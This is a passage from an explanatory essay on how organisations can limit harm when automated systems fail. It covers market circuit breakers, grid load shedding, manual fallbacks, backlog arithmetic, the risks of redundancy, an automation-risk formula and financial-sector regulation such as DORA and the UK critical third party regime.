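American stock exchanges now stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. They stop again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. The 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, and the index didn't fall 13% on any of them. This fits the idea that pauses calm a market, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

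A badly chosen limit can do harm. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute pause in stock trading when prices fell 5% and an early close when they fell 7%. This closed the market early on two of the first four days, and regulators then suspended the rule. Many people blamed the narrow gap between the limits, which gave traders a reason to sell quickly before the market shut.

A power grid can't pause, but it can cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied. On 9 August 2019, Britain lost several sources of power within moments of a lightning strike. Automatic equipment kept the rest of the grid running by cutting off about 1.1 million customers, around 5% of demand. Their power was back within an hour. But some trains had shut down automatically when the frequency fell and couldn't restart until a technician arrived, so passengers were stuck for much longer than the power cut lasted.

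A circuit breaker for an AI agent might stop it after it repeats an action too often or spends too much, but few organisations seem to have one. IT-Online's *Weak AI governance will lead to business-critical service disruptions* (2026) describes a Gartner survey of 298 infrastructure managers in the United States and Britain. In the previous year, 95% of the organisations had at least one incident involving an agent, but only 15% had automatic circuit breakers. The 15% is more informative than the 95%, because an "incident" can be trivial and Gartner, a consultancy, sells advice on such problems.

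Gartner's Nathan Hill warns that as managers come to depend on agents, they lose the freedom to switch them off. He recommends identifying in advance which agents must keep running. A circuit breaker on one of those agents is safe only if its work can wait or someone else can do it.

### Reduced service

An organisation can offer a reduced service instead of stopping completely. When the FAA stopped departures on 13 November 2026, it let life-saving, police and military flights continue, according to Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained*. A reduced service limits the harm from a failure, which is the fourth link. It also makes the third link easier to break, because people who take over have less to do.

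Everyone else has to wait as a result. Business Standard reports more than 11,500 cancelled or delayed flights on the Sunday, two days after the ground stop. The organisation must also decide beforehand whose needs come first, and keep that list somewhere it can be read without the machine. A city that stores its list of oxygen patients only in the delivery software can't put them first when the software fails.

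### Practised manual fallback

A manual fallback acts directly on the third link. If people use it often enough to run the service at near normal volume, it also breaks the first, because they no longer depend on the machine.

In December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff went to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the switches still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them.

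The fallbacks in November 2026 were less impressive. When Microsoft's email failed, some trading desks confirmed trades by phone, which made more work for the teams that settle them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Outage Delays Trade Checks and Settlement Work at Banks* (2026). ITPro's *The latest Microsoft outage won't be the last* reports that some firms resorted to fax machines. Many others couldn't open their incident response plans, which were stored on a service they could no longer reach, although printing a copy beforehand would have cost almost nothing.

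#### How large must a fallback be?

The number of cases left waiting is

(cases arriving per hour − cases people can process per hour) × hours.

Suppose a machine fails while 400 cases are arriving each hour, and people can process only 60 an hour without it. After four hours, (400 − 60) × 4 = 1,360 cases are waiting. If the repaired machine can handle 500 an hour, the backlog shrinks by 100 an hour and takes another 13.6 hours to clear. The four-hour failure therefore causes delays for almost 18 hours.

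To stop the queue from growing, the organisation would have to turn away 85% of new cases or find nearly seven times as many staff. A realistic plan must therefore cut demand, as NATS did in 2023 when it restricted flights, or decide which cases come first. If 50 of the 400 cases each hour are urgent, staff can deal with all of those and leave the rest. If 100 are urgent, 160 urgent cases will be waiting after four hours.

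Sorting the cases also takes time. Suppose twelve people handle the 60 cases an hour, each spending 12 minutes per case. If it takes one minute to decide whether a case is urgent, sorting 400 cases takes six hours and 40 minutes of work every hour. More than half the staff would be sorting, and the others could process only about 27 cases an hour. The plan works much better if the senders mark which cases are urgent.

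#### When to switch over and back

During an outage, customers often have to wait for someone else to fix the problem. Amy Stokes-Waters, who runs the security company The Cyber Escape Room Co., told ITPro that they must then decide when to stop waiting. Suppose waiting costs a company £10,000 an hour, and switching to manual work costs £60,000 and ends those losses. If the company waits six hours and then switches, it will lose at most twice what it would have lost had it known how long the outage would last. This is a sensible rule for invoicing, but a hospital might have to switch immediately.

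People also need to practise switching back to the machines. Cole Goodwin, who runs a Canadian technology company, told Khaleej Times that a merchant needs to know whether a payment went through before trying it again. Shops that took orders on paper must also enter them without duplicating orders the software had already accepted. A drill that ends when the manual work starts would miss these duplicates.

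### When backups make things worse

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan, who had studied accidents with nuclear weapons, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might make the facilities less secure. He gave three reasons. A single fault, such as a guard secretly helping the attackers, may defeat every layer of protection. Each guard may leave the work to the others. And managers who feel safer may take more risks.

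An example with invented numbers shows how the first of these can happen. Each guard has a 20% chance of missing an intruder, independently of the others, and a 0.5% chance of being a traitor who lets the intruder in. With n guards, the chance that an intruder succeeds is

1 − 0.995^n × (1 − 0.2^n).

This risk is about 20% with one guard, 5% with two and 2.1% with four. After that it rises, because each new guard adds more risk of treachery than protection. With ten guards, it is about as high as with two.

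In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with increasing numbers of guards to test Sagan's three hypotheses. The results supported two of them, including the one about the danger of a shared fault. A simulation can show that these effects could make extra guards harmful, but not how often this happens at real facilities.

Backups for machines have similar problems. In 2023, Britain's second flight-plan computer failed on the same input as the first. A backup also complicates the system, because it needs a switch between the two machines. Suppose the main machine and its backup each fail independently on 1% of days, and the switch causes an outage on 0.1% of days. The service then fails on about 0.11% of days, compared with 1% without the backup. The backup is well worth having, but the switch now causes about nine-tenths of the outages. A third machine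 would hardly help, so the money would be better spent on improving the switch.

Sagan's argument is therefore a reason to ask what would stop the backup from working, rather than to do without one. His point about carelessness is harder to quantify. Managers who have a backup may cut maintenance on the main machine, and then even an excellent backup gives less protection than they expect.

### How much should an organisation automate?

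An organisation can also limit the danger by leaving some decisions to people. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a formula for how far to go. They split the expected loss from each decision into three factors:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

P(F) is the chance that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure does harm, given the level of automation A. E[S | H] is the average loss when there is harm.

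The level A, which runs from 0 to 1, is the highest of three scores: how much the machine decides by itself, how hard it is for people to override it, and how slowly they notice a failure. An easy override therefore can't make up for slow detection. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to cut demand in August 2003, but they noticed the trouble so late that their A would have been high.

The middle factor is the most useful part. If harm follows whenever a faulty decision takes effect, as Srivastava and Sah assume, this factor is the share of faulty decisions that nobody stops. An organisation could estimate it by planting faults in a copy of its system and counting how many get through.

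In one example, a lender handles 1,000 loan applications a month. Its automated system gets 3% wrong, and each harmful mistake costs $50,000. With almost no human review, 85% of the mistakes do harm, which costs $1,275,000 a month. With review, 15% do harm, which costs $225,000. If the reviewers cost $100,000 a month, review leaves the lender $950,000 a month better off.

All these numbers are assumptions, and assuming that reviewers catch 85% of mistakes looks generous. If they caught only 59%, like Skitka's students, the mistakes they missed would cost $615,000 a month, and the reviewers would still be worth paying. But if each harmful mistake cost $5,000, they would save only $66,000, which is less than their pay.

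The best level of automation is the point where a little more would add as much to the expected loss as it saves in other costs. For example, suppose human work costs £80 × (1 − A) per decision and the expected loss is £100 × A², where A is the level of automation from 0 to 1. The total is £80 with no automation, £100 with full automation and only £64 at the best level, which is 0.4. If mistakes cost twice as much, the best level falls to 0.2.

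The framework is Bayesian because an organisation can start with a guess about how often failures do harm and revise it as evidence comes in. For example, it might start with a guess of 20% and give that guess the same weight as ten past failures, two of them harmful. If 14 of the next 40 failures do harm, the new estimate is (2 + 14) / (10 + 40) = 32%.

Srivastava and Sah apply the formula to the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after new software reactivated old code. They calculate that the chance of failure was about 98%, assuming a maximum loss of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure would do harm. This method is unsound because the size of a loss doesn't reveal how likely it was, just as a house can burn down even if the chance of a fire was tiny.

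They conclude that Knight should have put much more of its budget into controlling what the software could do, but they estimate that such controls would have cut the expected loss to $74 million, while better testing would have cut it to $45 million. Which was the better investment depends on what each would have cost, and they don't compare the costs.

The formula's main weakness when applied to the fragility claim is that it uses averages for single decisions. A hundred districts that run short on the same day count the same as a hundred that run short on different days, unless someone raises the severity figure because neighbours can't help. The formula also assumes that the failure rate doesn't depend on the level of automation. Srivastava and Sah concede that this may have been false at Knight, where heavy automation may have discouraged testing.

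Nobody has yet tested the framework on real data. Srivastava and Sah say this would take more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation. Experts would need to score how automated each system was, and researchers would need the size of each loss, the number of systems that had no incident, and records of failures that people caught in time. Aviation collects such records, but many other industries don't collect them consistently. Until somebody gathers the data, an organisation can use the formula to see which of its assumptions matter most, but it shouldn't trust the exact answer.

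### Voluntary advice and binding rules

A company has little reason to buy protection that mostly helps others, which is why the supermarket chain closed its manual planning team. The city could pay the chain the £1.5 million a year it would lose by keeping the team. A law could also require every chain to have such a team, so that none lost customers to a cheaper rival.

In the United States, Pendleton and colleagues offer advice to governments, companies and other organisations that use AI in critical infrastructure. Their advice is based on a year of research and draws heavily on established ways of introducing risky technology. Their most important recommendation is to act now. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues think the same thing is happening with AI, and that reliance on AI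 will become too expensive to reverse once it has displaced the people who could step in. They also think the current investment boom provides enough money to pay for precautions.

The comparison with the internet is a good argument for deciding on a fallback before installing the machine, while the staff and manual controls are still there. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is. Some precautions might also be cheaper later, since companies can often replace one language model with another quite quickly. The paper has no legal force, so a government or company would have to choose to adopt each precaution, and Pendleton and colleagues mention American resistance to regulation.

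The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has been binding on banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. They must report major computer incidents, test their continuity plans at least once a year and know how they would leave a supplier that supports a critical function. European authorities also oversee the suppliers they consider critical. They can penalise a supplier that withholds information, but they can only recommend changes to its service. If the supplier ignores the recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using it.

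*The UK Critical Third Party (CTP) Regime*, a guide from Escode, which sells resilience services, notes that the EU has published its first list of critical suppliers. The list came out in November 2025 and named 19 companies.

Britain took longer to reach the same stage. A Bank of England committee concluded in 2021 that relying on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability, as HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) recounts. Parliament created the necessary powers in 2023, and detailed rules followed in January 2025. But the rules apply only to suppliers the Treasury has named, and it named none for 18 months.

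On 13 July 2026, UK financial regulators began to oversee units of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). The regulators can demand information, assess how well the companies would cope with a failure, and make and enforce rules for them. Their oversight covers only the important services the companies provide to the financial sector (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). The list of designated companies doesn't include any that mainly develops AI models, although a parliamentary committee had recommended naming AI providers as well as cloud providers (Financial Institutions News, *Government announces first critical third party designations*, 2026). The Treasury can add companies later.

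Banks remain responsible for their own plans under both regimes. Since March 2025, British banks have also had to show that they can keep any disruption to their important services within a limit they set in advance. As with the city with two days of food, the test is whether the service can return before people suffer serious harm.

Neither regime has run long enough to show whether it makes outages rarer or shorter. Microsoft's email failed four months after British oversight began, but that is little time to change how a huge company works. The rules for finance don't protect a hospital that loses its email. A separate EU directive, NIS2, requires organisations in health, energy and transport to manage backups and plan for continuity, but countries have been slow to put it into national law.

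Any of these rules could produce a long plan that nobody has tested. A regulator would learn more by asking an organisation to switch its machine off for an afternoon, under safe conditions, and count how many cases people can process by hand.
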